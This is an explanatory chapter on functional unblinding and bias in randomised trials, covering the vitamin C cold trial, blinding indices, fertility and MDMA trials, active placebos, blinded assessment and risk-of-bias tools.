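Participants or assessors may infer the assigned arm from the treatment's effects even when nobody tells them, which is called functional unblinding. For example, a dry mouth can reveal an active drug, and a painless procedure can reveal a sham. Graders may similarly recognise a treated AI model by the way it answers. A trial described as double-blind can then have the biases of an open-label trial.

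However, a correct guess doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. A patient who feels much better may conclude that she had the real treatment. Because she made that guess after improving, it can't explain the improvement.

### Vitamin C for the common cold

*Ascorbic Acid for the Common Cold* (Karlowski, Chalmers and colleagues, 1975) reported a trial that became a textbook example of broken blinding. For nine months, 311 volunteers, all employees of the US National Institutes of Health, took daily capsules of either vitamin C (3 grams a day) or lactose, a milk sugar. They took extra capsules for the first five days of any cold. These also contained either vitamin C or lactose, which made four groups.

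The researchers were rushing to start before the autumn rise in colds and had no time to make a placebo that tasted like vitamin C. Some volunteers tasted what was in their capsules and could use the taste as a clue, since vitamin C is sour and the lactose in the placebo is sweet. More people dropped out on placebo (44%) than on vitamin C (34%), which made the researchers suspicious. At the end, they asked the 190 remaining volunteers to guess what they had taken. Of those who guessed about their daily capsules, 79 were right and 23 were wrong.

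The table shows how many days colds lasted for people who took only lactose and for people who took vitamin C in both kinds of capsule. The "unblinded" volunteers were apparently those who had guessed their arm correctly, and the "blinded" ones were those who had guessed wrongly or not at all.

| | Lactose only | Vitamin C only | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
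| "Unblinded" | 8.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| "Blinded" | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.2 |

Vitamin C seemed to shorten colds by almost four days among volunteers who had guessed their arm correctly, but not at all among those who didn't know what they were taking. Across all volunteers, four of the 20 symptoms were significantly milder with daily vitamin C, but no symptom was significantly milder among those who didn't know. Karlowski and colleagues concluded that the broken blinding might explain the effects just as well as the vitamin.

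*Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* lists several textbooks that repeated this explanation, often more confidently than the researchers had stated it. Some later accounts added that volunteers examined their capsules in laboratories, but *The most influential trial on vitamin C and the common cold* points out that the original report gives no evidence for this.

Karlowski and colleagues asked whether the volunteers had tasted their capsules and then felt better, or had felt better and then guessed vitamin C. They compared correct guessers who admitted tasting their capsules with those who didn't, but the groups were too small to tell.

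In *Vitamin C, the Placebo Effect, and the Common Cold*, Hemilä (1996) argued for the second explanation. Many people already believed that vitamin C makes colds milder, so participants with mild colds would have had a reason to guess vitamin C. He cited a companion report on volunteers who took lactose every day but hadn't tasted it. Those who caught colds tended to suspect placebo, and those who didn't tended to suspect vitamin C. Since none of them was taking daily vitamin C, their health must have influenced their guesses.

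Hemilä also noticed that the "blinded" and "unblinded" groups together had only 144 of the trial's 249 colds. He calculated by subtraction that vitamin C shortened the other 105 by about 1.4 days, from 7.2 to 5.8. The benefit was therefore not confined to the people the team had classed as unblinded.

Another of his arguments is weaker because it rests on a difference of a quarter of a day, which could easily be chance. Few volunteers could identify the extra capsules, but these shortened colds by 0.74 days, compared with 0.49 for the daily ones. He reasons that if volunteers' knowing what they were taking had produced the benefit, the daily capsules should have shortened colds more.

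The trial can't show whether vitamin C works, because both explanations may be partly true. The best evidence comes from other trials. *Vitamin C reduces the severity of common colds*, a meta-analysis of 15 comparisons, none from Karlowski's trial, supports a real effect.

### Two indices of blinding

Researchers often summarise participants' guesses with a blinding index. Bang's index gives a separate result for each arm:

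Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index runs from −1, when everyone guesses incorrectly, to 1, when everyone guesses correctly. If 60 people in an arm guess correctly, 20 guess incorrectly and 20 don't know, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. If 40 guess correctly, 40 guess incorrectly and 20 don't know, it is 0, the value expected from random guessing.

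If people without any clue are right as often as they are wrong, subtracting the wrong guesses from the correct ones removes the lucky guesses and leaves the share of people who really had a clue. For the daily capsules in the vitamin C trial, 40 people on vitamin C guessed correctly, 12 guessed incorrectly, and 49 didn't know, so the index is (40 − 12) / 101 = 0.28. For people on lactose, it is (39 − 11) / 89 = 0.31. For the extra capsules, the figures are only 0.13 and 0.03. Hemilä used the same subtraction to estimate that 56 of the 190 volunteers, about 29%, really knew what their daily capsules contained.

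The two arms' results need to be read together. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 people in the acupuncture arm guessed acupuncture and 11 guessed sham. In the sham arm, 36 guessed acupuncture and 9 guessed sham. Counting only these answers, Bang's index is 0.50 in the acupuncture arm and −0.60 in the sham arm. Although both values are far from zero, about three-quarters of the people in each arm believed they had received acupuncture. Participants in the two arms were similarly hopeful, so the effects of that hope should largely cancel out in the comparison.

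James's index combines both arms in one number, from 0 when everyone guesses correctly to 1 when everyone answers "don't know". A result clearly below 0.5 suggests unblinding. If the two arms are the same size and give the same pattern of answers, the indices are related as follows:

James's index = (1 + share of "don't know" answers − Bang's index) / 2

With 60 correct guesses, 20 incorrect and 20 "don't know" in each arm, James's index is (1 + 0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.40. With 40 correct, none incorrect and 60 "don't know", it rises to 0.60, while Bang's index is 0.40 in both cases. James's index counts "don't know" as a sign of successful blinding. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical* explains that Bang and colleagues wanted an alternative because some people may say "don't know" out of caution even when they have a fairly good idea of their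 arm.

### Why a correct guess may not mean failed blinding

Both indices measure whether people guess correctly, not how they arrive at their guesses. Suppose that the back-pain tablet from the first section works, and that 70 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 controls improve. The tablet and the placebo are indistinguishable, but everyone who improves guesses "tablet" and everyone else guesses "placebo".

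| | Treated patients who improved | Controls who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Guessed correctly | 70 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Guessed incorrectly | 0 of 30 | 50 of 50 |

Bang's index in the treated arm is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.40. Participants' only clue to their arm was how they felt, so the index is positive because the tablet works.

Splitting the results by guess is even more misleading. The tablet looks like a perfect cure among people who guessed correctly and disastrous among those who guessed incorrectly. The split would produce the same two extremes if the tablet did nothing and 50 people improved in each arm. Real patients don't guess so mechanically, but even a weaker tendency to guess this way would create a pattern like the one in the vitamin C trial.

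Analyzing only the patients who failed to guess their arm is also unsafe. Hemilä gives the example of penicillin. Patients it cures may work out that they received it, so an analysis of those who remained "blinded" would be left with people whose bacteria resist the drug, and penicillin would look useless.

Asking early avoids much of this ambiguity, because patients who haven't had time to improve can't use improvement as a clue. The ORBITA-2 stent trial, described earlier, tested the blinding before patients left hospital. It also helps to ask participants the reason for their guess, since an answer like "the capsule tasted sweet" points to a faulty placebo, while "my pain has gone" may point to a treatment that works. But early questions miss clues that emerge later, and asking repeatedly may encourage participants to look for them.

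CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, dropped its item on the success of blinding in 2010. According to *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, it did so because the effect of guesses on behaviour matters more than the guesses themselves. Correct guesses are also hard to interpret. If a treatment works, participants may guess their arm from its effects, and readers could wrongly conclude that the blinding failed.

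### Guesses in two fertility trials

*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026) describes a survey that randomised when participants had to guess their arm. The survey was part of two trials in couples trying to conceive through intercourse. In endometrial scratching, a clinician passes a thin tube through the cervix and takes a small sample of the womb's lining. In the sham procedure, the clinician moved the tube around in the vagina without entering the cervix.

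The researchers asked some women to guess soon after the procedure and others three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Of the 278 women who answered, 161 guessed correctly, 58 guessed incorrectly and 59 didn't know. James's index was 0.42 (0.36 to 0.48), which suggests that the blinding was imperfect. The table gives Bang's index with its 95% confidence interval.

| | Early guess | Late guess |
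|---|---|---|
| Scratching arm | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) | 0.41 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Sham arm | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.39) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.48) |

The early result for the scratching arm shows that the sham failed to blind many women, since they couldn't yet know whether they would conceive. Their reasons also support this. Of those who correctly guessed scratching and gave a reason, 64% mentioned pain. Women rated the pain of scratching at 4.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 for the sham.

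The late guesses show that outcomes influence guesses as well. All nine women who conceived in the scratching arm guessed they had been scratched. Five of the eight who conceived in the sham arm guessed the same, compared with 15 of the 62 in that arm who did not conceive. Neither trial found that scratching improves the chance of pregnancy. Women apparently credited the procedure with a pregnancy it hadn't caused, and in the sham arm this made their guesses wrong. Only 17 of the late guessers conceived, so the effect on the indices was small.

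The researchers found no sign that the guesses changed behaviour in ways that would favour scratching. If anything, women who thought they had received the sham reported slightly more frequent or better-timed intercourse. Departures from the trial's instructions were about equally common in the two arms (24 and 23 women). These records came largely from the women's own diaries, and the trials were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

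Guessing the arm may have mattered less than being told it. In earlier open-label trials of endometrial scratching before in vitro fertilisation, some women in the control arms arranged to have the procedure elsewhere or withdrew because they were unhappy with their assignment. More women in the scratching arms than in the control arms had an embryo transferred. A sham procedure may therefore be better than none, even if some participants guess their arm.

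### MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder

Psychedelic drugs are much harder to disguise than a scratch. Lykos Therapeutics asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Its two main trials compared three sessions of MDMA with three of placebo, both with psychotherapy. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, FDA (2024) called such studies "nearly impossible to blind" because MDMA strongly alters mood, sensation and thinking.

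Both trials found a significant benefit on a clinician's rating of PTSD symptoms. The rating fell by 24.5 points with MDMA and 12.6 with placebo in the first trial, and by 23.7 and 14.8 in the second. The FDA accepted a fall of 10 points as a response to treatment. At the FDA's request, the second trial also asked participants at the end which drug they thought they had taken.

| Participant's belief | MDMA arm (52) | Placebo arm (44) |
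|---|---|---|
| Positive it was MDMA | 41 | 2 |
| Thought it was MDMA | 8 | 7 |
| Could not tell | 2 | 2 |
| Thought it was placebo | 0 | 14 |
| Positive it was placebo | 1 | 19 |

Bang's index is (49 − 1) / 52 = 0.92 in the MDMA arm and (33 − 9) / 44 = 0.55 in the placebo arm. The researchers collected these guesses late, so some people may have guessed from their recovery. But recovery can't have been the main clue, because people in the placebo arm improved by almost 15 points on average and three-quarters of them still recognised that they had taken a placebo. In that arm, 28 of 44 people gave the absence of any effects as a reason. In the MDMA arm, 45 of 52 cited a positive mental or emotional effect, although that answer could refer to the session itself or to feeling better afterwards.

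Lykos used independent raters who didn't know which arm each participant was in to score symptoms. That guards against the raters' own hopes, but the raters had to rely on what participants told them about their nightmares and fears. The FDA also thought the staff who sat with participants during sessions could probably tell who had taken MDMA, which might have affected the care they gave.

The FDA could not determine how much of the benefit came from expectation. Participants who took MDMA may have expected to recover, and those on placebo may have been disappointed. The FDA noted that the placebo arm improved, so disappointment did not seem to have made symptoms worse, but it could still have made the improvement smaller.

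A follow-up at least six months after the trials found that the difference between the arms had persisted. The FDA considered this possible evidence of a real effect but pointed out that nobody knows how long the effects of expectations last in people with PTSD. Many participants were also missing from the follow-up, and some had used MDMA, ketamine or other treatments in the meantime.

### What part unblinding played in the refusal

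FDA's *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) listed functional unblinding first among the points about the drug's effectiveness for the advisers to discuss in June 2024. The advisers voted 9 to 2 against its effectiveness and 10 to 1 against the view that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024). Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA committee concerned about bias votes no on psychedelic in PTSD* reports that members who voted no on effectiveness cited concerns about functional unblinding.

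The FDA refused approval in August 2024 and published its letter to Lykos in September 2025. Unblinding is less prominent in the letter than it was in the committee's debate. FDA (2025) objected first that the trials had failed to record "positive" effects such as euphoria, which it needed to judge the drug's safety and potential for abuse, and second that Lykos had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond the 18-week trials.

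Functional unblinding was part of the third objection, which concerned who had joined the trials. About 40% of participants had taken MDMA before, roughly twice the rate that FDA found among people with moderate or severe mental illness. Previous users are more likely to recognise the drug and to expect it to help. FDA wrote that it could not establish that the drug worked because of these limitations and the lack of evidence for a lasting benefit.

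Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA therapy asks for another Phase III trial* reports Lykos's reply that functional unblinding was very unlikely to explain the effect adequately. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Releases Complete Response Letter on Declining MDMA-Assisted Therapy for PTSD* (2025) reports that MAPS, which developed the therapy used in the trials, accused FDA of changing its advice on study design. FDA had indeed agreed to an inactive placebo, knowing that participants might recognise the drug. It had discussed a low-dose control with the company, but low doses had made some participants anxious in earlier trials.

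For a new trial, FDA recommended including few or no people who had used psychedelics, measuring participants' expectations at the start, and asking participants, therapists and raters at the end whether they knew the assigned arm. It also suggested considering a low-dose arm, a form of active placebo. FDA still wants the kind of information that the CONSORT reporting guidelines no longer call for. The two positions are compatible because guesses can reveal a problem even when they can't show how much it changed the result.

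### Separating the experience from the belief

Blinding has also been a problem in trials of drugs other than MDMA. *Psilocybin in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* cites a trial of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in which 79% of the placebo group identified their arm after the first session. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* summarises a 2026 review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, which found that fewer than a third had checked the blinding. *The application of esketamine in cancer-related depressive states* cites similar problems with blinding in most of 40 trials of ketamine and the related drug esketamine, which can make people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings.

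Some researchers think blinding is the wrong test for psychedelics. *A Tragedy of Errors* argues that patients probably need the conscious experience in order to change, and compares psychedelics with disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol. Blinded trials have not shown that disulfiram works better than placebo, but open-label trials have found a benefit, probably because patients avoid alcohol only if they know it will make them ill. In a blinded trial, fear of the reaction may deter drinking in both arms, so comparing the arms would not show its effect.

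The comparison supports only part of the case for psychedelics. A psychedelic experience might help because of what the patient feels or thinks during it, which would be an effect of the drug. It might also help because she realises that she has received a promising new treatment, and another impressive treatment might help just as much in that way. When nearly everyone who has the experience also recognises the drug, a placebo-controlled trial can't separate these two effects.

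Researchers could completely hide which treatment patients receive by giving people with depression either ketamine or a salt-water placebo while they are under general anaesthesia for surgery. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would have to come from something they shared, such as the hope of having received ketamine. But anaesthesia also removes the experience of the drug, so the same result would fit the view that ketamine works through that experience. The anaesthetics might also interfere with ketamine.

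Another approach is to compare psychedelics with treatments that patients also know they are getting. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* describes a recent meta-analysis that compared psychedelic trials with open-label trials of antidepressants to make the amount of unblinding more equal. It found no statistically significant difference in depression outcomes. The apparent advantage of psychedelics over antidepressants may therefore come partly from comparing trials with different degrees of blinding. The result doesn't establish that the treatments are equally good, because the patients and the intensity of treatment differed between trials. Knowing the treatment also doesn't affect everyone in the same way, since a patient may hope for much more from psilocybin than from a familiar tablet.

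Comparing two treatments directly in one trial avoids the differences between trials, but participants can still have higher hopes for one treatment than the other. In a trial of psilocybin against the antidepressant escitalopram, the main measure was self-rated depression after six weeks. It showed no significant difference between the arms, but several secondary measures favoured psilocybin.

Researchers have also compared different doses of the same drug. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry* reports a follow-up study, COMP004, in which the benefit of a single 25 mg dose of psilocybin lasted longer over 52 weeks than that of 1 mg or 10 mg. Telling patients that everyone receives some psilocybin gives the controls less reason to be disappointed. But patients may still recognise a high dose by its strength, and COMP004 was an observational follow-up rather than a new randomised trial.

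## What can a trial do to reduce the bias?

A placebo addresses bias from patients' hopes, and blinding the analyst addresses bias in the analysis, so neither can replace the other. Researchers therefore have to ask who could know the arm and what each person could do with that knowledge. Some safeguards cost almost nothing, while others are expensive or change the care the trial was meant to test.

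### Participants and care providers

Drug trials usually reduce the bias with a matched placebo. The match can fail, as it did in the vitamin C trial, where some volunteers could taste which capsules they had. Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fool's gold?* that a placebo may have to match the drug's taste, texture, smell, colour and viscosity, which can be expensive. Watson (2020), of the York Trials Unit in England, warns that researchers can underestimate this work and may struggle to obtain a good placebo without help from a drug company.

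If the packs are labelled "drug A" and "drug B", a doctor who breaks the code for one patient in an emergency learns every other patient's arm. Giving each patient's pack its own number avoids this. But the doctor may still connect the symptom that caused the emergency with the drug, and suspect that other patients with that symptom are taking the same drug.

When one treatment is a tablet and the other an injection, a trial can use a double-dummy design, because a single matched placebo can't disguise the difference. Every patient gets both a tablet and an injection. One arm gets the real tablet and a salt-water injection, and the other gets a dummy tablet and the real injection. Sackett (2004), in *Turning a blind eye*, recalls a double-dummy trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, for threatened stroke. It had four regimens (either drug alone, both or neither), and when the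 doctors guessed their patients' regimens at the end, they did worse than chance.

The drawback of a double-dummy design is that patients have more treatment than they need. A double-dummy version of the ganciclovir trial described earlier would have stopped the eye doctors from favouring the infusion, but people with AIDS who were already taking an effective capsule would also have had salt-water infusions.

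For procedures, the equivalent of a placebo is a sham, as in the trials of renal denervation and stents. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations for stroke research, advises against a sham that poses an unacceptable risk. Anand and colleagues give infection from a placebo injection and muscle problems from sham physiotherapy as examples of harm. A sham can also fail because it feels different from the real procedure, as it did for many women in the endometrial scratching trials.

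The person performing a procedure nearly always knows whether it is real. One solution is to hand the patient over afterwards to staff who don't know, as ORBITA-2 did. This is harder in psychotherapy, where the therapist is present throughout. *Seeing is believing* (Juul, Gluud and colleagues, 2020) discusses whether researchers could train people with little knowledge of psychotherapy to deliver one type without telling them which it is. Patients new to therapy might then remain unaware too. This would keep the therapists from favouring a method they already believed in, but they might still become attached to the only one they knew, and the trial would test therapy given by novices.

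If care providers know the arm, a trial can still limit how they act on that knowledge. The protocol can fix the number and length of visits, list the painkillers that patients may take, and specify when a doctor may change a dose. Staff record any other treatment in both arms. These rules can't stop a patient from buying ibuprofen or change his hopes for the treatment. They can even increase the exaggeration, because they prevent extra treatment of controls that would otherwise narrow the gap between the arms.

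### Do active placebos help?

An ordinary placebo doesn't reproduce a drug's side effects. An active placebo contains a substance that imitates some of them but isn't meant to treat the illness. Researchers have used atropine this way in trials of tricyclic antidepressants.

Cochrane's 2023 review *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* covers 21 trials, with 1,462 participants, that directly compared active placebos with ordinary ones. Such trials don't need a drug arm, because it would cancel out, as the acupuncture arm did earlier. If people feel better on the active placebo than on the ordinary one, perhaps because the side effects persuade them they have the real drug, trials with ordinary placebos exaggerate the drug's benefit.

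In the fourteen trials with suitable outcomes reported by participants, the standardised mean difference (SMD) between active and ordinary placebos was −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.04), slightly in favour of the active placebo. A drug with an SMD of −0.30 against an ordinary placebo would therefore have one of −0.22 against an active placebo. In the five trials with a low risk of bias, the difference was −0.24 (−0.34 to −0.13), which would reduce the same drug's SMD to −0.06. However, those five were not typical clinical trials, so their result may not apply to ordinary patients.

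People who took active placebos had about three times the odds of harm (odds ratio 3.08, 1.56 to 6.07). This suggests that the placebos often imitated the drug's side effects, but it also means that controls had side effects from a substance that wasn't expected to help them. If the substance does relieve the illness a little, the trial will understate the drug's effect.

*Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues, 2025) compared trials that used active placebos with separate trials of similar drugs that used ordinary placebos. In the main analysis, of 727 trials in 64 meta-analyses, the ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.98 (0.77 to 1.24). Trials with ordinary placebos showed 2% more benefit on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

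The two studies are compatible. The Cochrane review's −0.08 converts to an ROR of 0.87 (0.70 to 1.08) using the formula from the first section, and the two studies' intervals overlap widely. Neither study shows that active placebos are unnecessary. In the second study, the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the ROR of a new meta-analysis would fall, ran from 0.33 to 2.92. Active placebos might matter a great deal for some drugs, but Laursen and colleagues couldn't identify which ones. The case for using them is strongest when a drug has obvious side effects and patients report its benefit themselves.

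### Outcome assessors

A trial can often blind the assessor even if everyone else knows each patient's arm. The simplest method is to bring in an assessor who has no part in the patients' care. Staff can ask patients not to mention their treatment, and cover a scar or a dressing that would reveal it.

Central reading goes further by having the hospital send scans, photographs or recordings to a reader elsewhere, after removing names, dates and anything else that identifies the arm. The hospital may also need to crop images, because a metal implant on an X-ray reveals the arm. Brown and colleagues note that blinded central review can be useful even in a double-blind cancer trial, since a drug's side effects may reveal the arm to the local doctor but don't usually appear on the scan. Regulators including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommend it for trials intended to support a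 drug's approval. It costs more, though, and readers still often disagree about whether a tumour has grown.

The trials that used two assessors, described earlier, are the best evidence for these methods. They suggest that blinding assessors prevents substantial exaggeration of effects on subjective outcomes, although the MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues found no average effect of blinding. Blinding assessors removes only the bias in their own judgment. The raters in the MDMA trials, for example, still had to rely on what participants told them.

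An adjudication committee is a panel of specialists who review records of possible events, such as heart attacks, without knowing the arm. It can judge only the cases it receives. Suppose a heart drug does nothing. In each arm, 40 patients have chest pain that might be a heart attack, and for 20 of them it is. The hospital doctors, who know the arms, send the committee all 40 cases from the control arm but only 30 from the treated arm, because they attribute the other ten to indigestion. If five of those ten were heart attacks, the committee will count 15 in the treated arm and 20 in the control arm. The drug will appear to prevent a quarter of heart attacks, even though the committee judged every case correctly.

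A trial can reduce this problem by making referral automatic. For instance, a computer could refer to the committee every patient whose blood test for heart damage exceeds a set level. The hospital doctor would still decide who has the test, so the trial also needs a rule for when to order one.

### Analysts

A data manager can blind an analyst by replacing the names of the arms with codes such as A and B. The analyst then cleans the data, decides which patients to exclude and runs the planned tests before anyone reveals which arm is which. The team can also draft two versions of its conclusions, one for each possible meaning of the codes.

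Codes that hide the arms' identities can be easy to break. If 40 people in arm A and five in arm B report a dry mouth, the analyst will know which arm took the drug. It helps to keep side effects in a separate file until she finishes the main analysis. Alternatively, she can write and test her program on data with the arms shuffled at random, and run it on the real assignments only once.

Coding alone doesn't prevent selective reporting, so a trial also needs an analysis plan that specifies the main outcome, the time point, the exclusions and the handling of missing data. The team should finalize the plan before anyone can compare the arms. This matters particularly in an open-label trial, because doctors may have noticed how patients in each arm are doing long before the statistician sees any data, and a plan written halfway through could reflect what they have seen.

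These methods are supported more by logic than by measurements of how much bias they prevent, but they cost little and don't affect patients. Juul and colleagues describe data managers, statisticians and the people who write the conclusions as easy to blind. But in the psychotherapy trials they examined, published in leading psychiatry journals in 2017 and 2018, these people were typically unblinded or their blinding status was unclear. Assessors were adequately blinded more often, in 58.7% of trials.

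### Open trials with blinded assessment

In a *prospective randomised open blinded endpoint* (PROBE) trial, researchers conceal each assignment until the patient has enrolled, then tell the patient and their doctor which treatment it is. Care continues much as it would outside a trial. Assessors who don't know the assigned treatment, often an adjudication committee, decide whether each outcome has occurred.

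Blinding only the assessors, as in a PROBE (prospective randomized open blinded end-point) trial, leaves performance bias in place, so this design best suits questions such as whether offering a drug openly reduces deaths or strokes.

PROBE doesn't prevent bias in outcomes that patients report, because a blinded researcher can only record the score that a hopeful patient gives. Anand and colleagues write that blinded assessment reduces both observer bias and response bias, their term for inaccurate answers by participants. But it can't reduce response bias when the participants know their arm.

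Even outcomes that look objective can depend on a patient's report. A committee can assess a suspected minor stroke only if the patient says that her arm felt numb for ten minutes, and she might not mention it if she trusts her new drug.

If no blinded assessor is available, Anand and colleagues suggest choosing an objective outcome or making a subjective one less flexible, for example by using a five-point scale instead of a ten-point one. An objective outcome is a good choice only if it answers the trial's question. Counting deaths wouldn't show whether a treatment relieves knee pain. The shorter scale probably doesn't help much. If hope lowers everyone's underlying rating by half a point on the ten-point scale, about half of the patients will move down by one point after rounding. On a five-point scale, where each step is worth two of the old points, only about a quarter will move, but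 each will move twice as far, so the average shift is the same.

The table compares the methods by the routes they close.

| Method | Patients' feelings and reports | Behaviour and care | Assessors' judgment | Choices in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched placebo, double dummy or sham | Yes, unless patients recognise their arm | Yes, if care providers are blinded too | Only if assessors are blinded too | No |
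| Active placebo | As above, and better at hiding side effects | As above | As above | No |
| Rules for co-treatment | No | Partly | No | No |
| Blinded assessor or central reader | No | No | Yes | No |
| Adjudication committee | No | No | Only for the cases it receives | No |
| PROBE | No | No | Yes, for outcomes that blinded assessors judge | No |
| Coded arms and a fixed plan | No | No | No | Mostly |

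### How to judge an open-label trial

An open-label trial may give a reliable count of deaths and an unreliable pain score, so readers shouldn't dismiss the whole trial. Reviewers therefore apply RoB 2, Cochrane's 2019 tool for rating the risk of bias in randomised trials, to one result at a time. It covers five areas, two of which deal directly with blinding.

The first concerns departures from the intended treatment. The reviewer asks whether participants knew their arm during the trial, and whether the people delivering their care did. If either group knew, or might have, she asks whether this changed anyone's treatment *because of the trial*. One example is a control patient who is disappointed and arranges to have the new procedure elsewhere. Stopping a tablet because it makes the patient ill doesn't count, since that happens in ordinary care too. She then asks whether the changes probably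 affected the outcome and whether they were balanced between the arms.

The second area is measurement. After checking that the method was suitable and the same in both arms, the reviewer asks three questions about blinding:

1. Did the outcome assessors know which treatment participants had received?
2. If so, could that have influenced their assessment?
3. If it could have, is it likely that it did?

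If the measurement had no other problems, the risk is low when the answer to either of the first two questions is no. RoB 2 gives the rating "some concerns" if influence was possible but unlikely, and "high" if it was likely. When patients report their own outcomes, they are the assessors. In an open-label version of the back-pain trial, deaths would have a low risk of bias, and so would X-rays read by a blinded radiologist. Pain scores from patients with high hopes for the tablet would have a high risk.

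RoB 2 also asks, in a separate area, whether the researchers finalised their analysis plan before they had access to unblinded outcome data.

The third question about measurement relies heavily on the reviewer's judgment, and reviewers made many mistakes even with the older version of the tool. Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues, in *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors*, checked 8,656 judgments in 575 Cochrane reviews and found that 22% didn't follow Cochrane's own handbook. Of the 3,374 ratings of low risk, 1,241 should have been "unclear", because the reviewers' comments didn't support a more favourable rating. In 70% of the judgments, the reviewers gave a single rating for all outcomes, which is risky when a trial measures both deaths and pain.

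Readers' judgments about bias depend on what trial reports disclose. CONSORT 2025 asks researchers to report who was blinded after assignment, how they were blinded, and how similar the treatments were. It also asks them to report what other care each arm received, so readers can check for unequal co-treatment, and where to find the protocol and analysis plan, so readers can check whether the planned outcomes changed.

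Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, write that reports often don't identify which groups were blinded, despite earlier guidelines. In the cancer trials that Brown and colleagues examined, those with a statistically significant main result had three times the odds of explaining who assessed it and whether they were blinded (odds ratio 3.05, 1.60 to 5.81). This information appeared in 184 of 222 industry-funded trials but only four of 15 without industry funding. A missing description is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the assessors knew the assigned arm.

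### Subtracting a plausible bias

A reader who suspects bias can use a sensitivity analysis to test whether a plausible amount of it would change the conclusion. Suppose an open-label trial assigns 400 people with leg ulcers to a new dressing and 400 to the usual one. A nurse who knows which dressing each person received finds that 100 ulcers remain unhealed with the new dressing and 130 with the usual one. The odds ratio for remaining unhealed is (100/300) / (130/270) = 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.94.

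Dividing the observed result by an assumed ROR removes the assumed bias:

adjusted odds ratio = observed odds ratio / ROR

On the logarithmic scale, this is a subtraction. The table tries four values from earlier sections.

| Assumed ROR | Where it comes from | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No bias, close to MetaBLIND's average for assessors | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.94) |
| 0.90 | The smallest exaggeration that Pitre and colleagues thought mattered | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.05) |
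| 0.76 | Trials in which both assessors had scored the same patients | 0.91 (0.67 to 1.24) |
| 0.64 | All 21 trials with two assessors and a binary outcome | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.47) |

Even the smallest of these biases makes the result compatible with no benefit, and the largest removes the apparent benefit. The upper limit of the original interval is 0.94, so an exaggeration of 6% would bring it to 1. It would take an exaggeration of 31% to account for the whole estimate.

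The intervals in the table are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about the bias. The ROR of 0.76 has an interval of 0.61 to 0.94. The standard error is 0.157 for the logarithm of the trial's odds ratio and 0.110 for that of the ROR, which combine to √(0.157² + 0.110²) = 0.192. With this standard error, the adjusted result is 0.91 (0.63 to 1.33). This interval still includes only the uncertainty about the average bias, and the nurse in this trial may be more or less biased than average.

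For this reason, the four results show how much the conclusion depends on trusting the nurse, not the "corrected" effect of the dressing.

For patient-reported outcomes, the choice of bias estimate matters even more. If an open-label trial finds an SMD of −0.50 for pain, subtracting the −0.56 from the trials of complementary treatments leaves no benefit. Subtracting −0.05, the equivalent of MetaBLIND's estimate, leaves −0.45. Which result is closer to the truth will remain unclear until researchers resolve the conflict between those studies.

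### The case against routine blinding

The *BMJ* published MetaBLIND in January 2020 with two commentaries. In *Blindsided*, Drucker and Chan (2020) challenged what their subtitle called the dogma of masking. In *Fool's gold?*, Anand and colleagues argued that researchers often blind patients and doctors without a good reason, and that doing so can make a trial worse.

They argue that money spent on matching tablets can't go towards training staff or enrolling more patients. They also cite trials that compared blinded and open versions of the same study and found that fewer people were willing to join the blinded one. People wanted a named drug, or at least to know what was in the tablets. In another study, about a quarter of patients had concerns about receiving a placebo.

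Blinding can also be dangerous. A placebo-controlled trial tested fibrinogen, a clotting protein, for severe bleeding after childbirth. Solely to maintain the blinding, doctors had to wait 15 minutes after giving the assigned treatment before trying any other new treatment. Drugs that need frequent dose changes, such as some anticoagulants, are easier to disguise at a fixed dose, but a fixed dose may be unsafe.

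Blinding may not last for the whole trial. While their trials were still running, members of PatientsLikeMe, an online community, compared side effects to work out who was getting the drug. Some researchers have also broken the blinding, by comparing pills or searching patients' restricted notes.

The argument about realism is more fundamental. Anand and colleagues imagine someone choosing an acne cream in a pharmacy. The brand may affect how he uses the cream and how he judges his skin, and a blinded comparison of the ingredients leaves out these effects. Likewise, people may respond differently when they know their therapist is highly experienced, and outside a trial they usually would know.

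#### Replies to the argument

Juul and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, writing that researchers should always use blinding and ideally blind everyone from the participants to the people who draw the conclusions. *The ethics of COVID-19 treatment studies* argues that if researchers have a duty to test unproven treatments in the best possible trials, then drug trials should be adequately blinded. But more COVID-19 drug trials were open than blinded.

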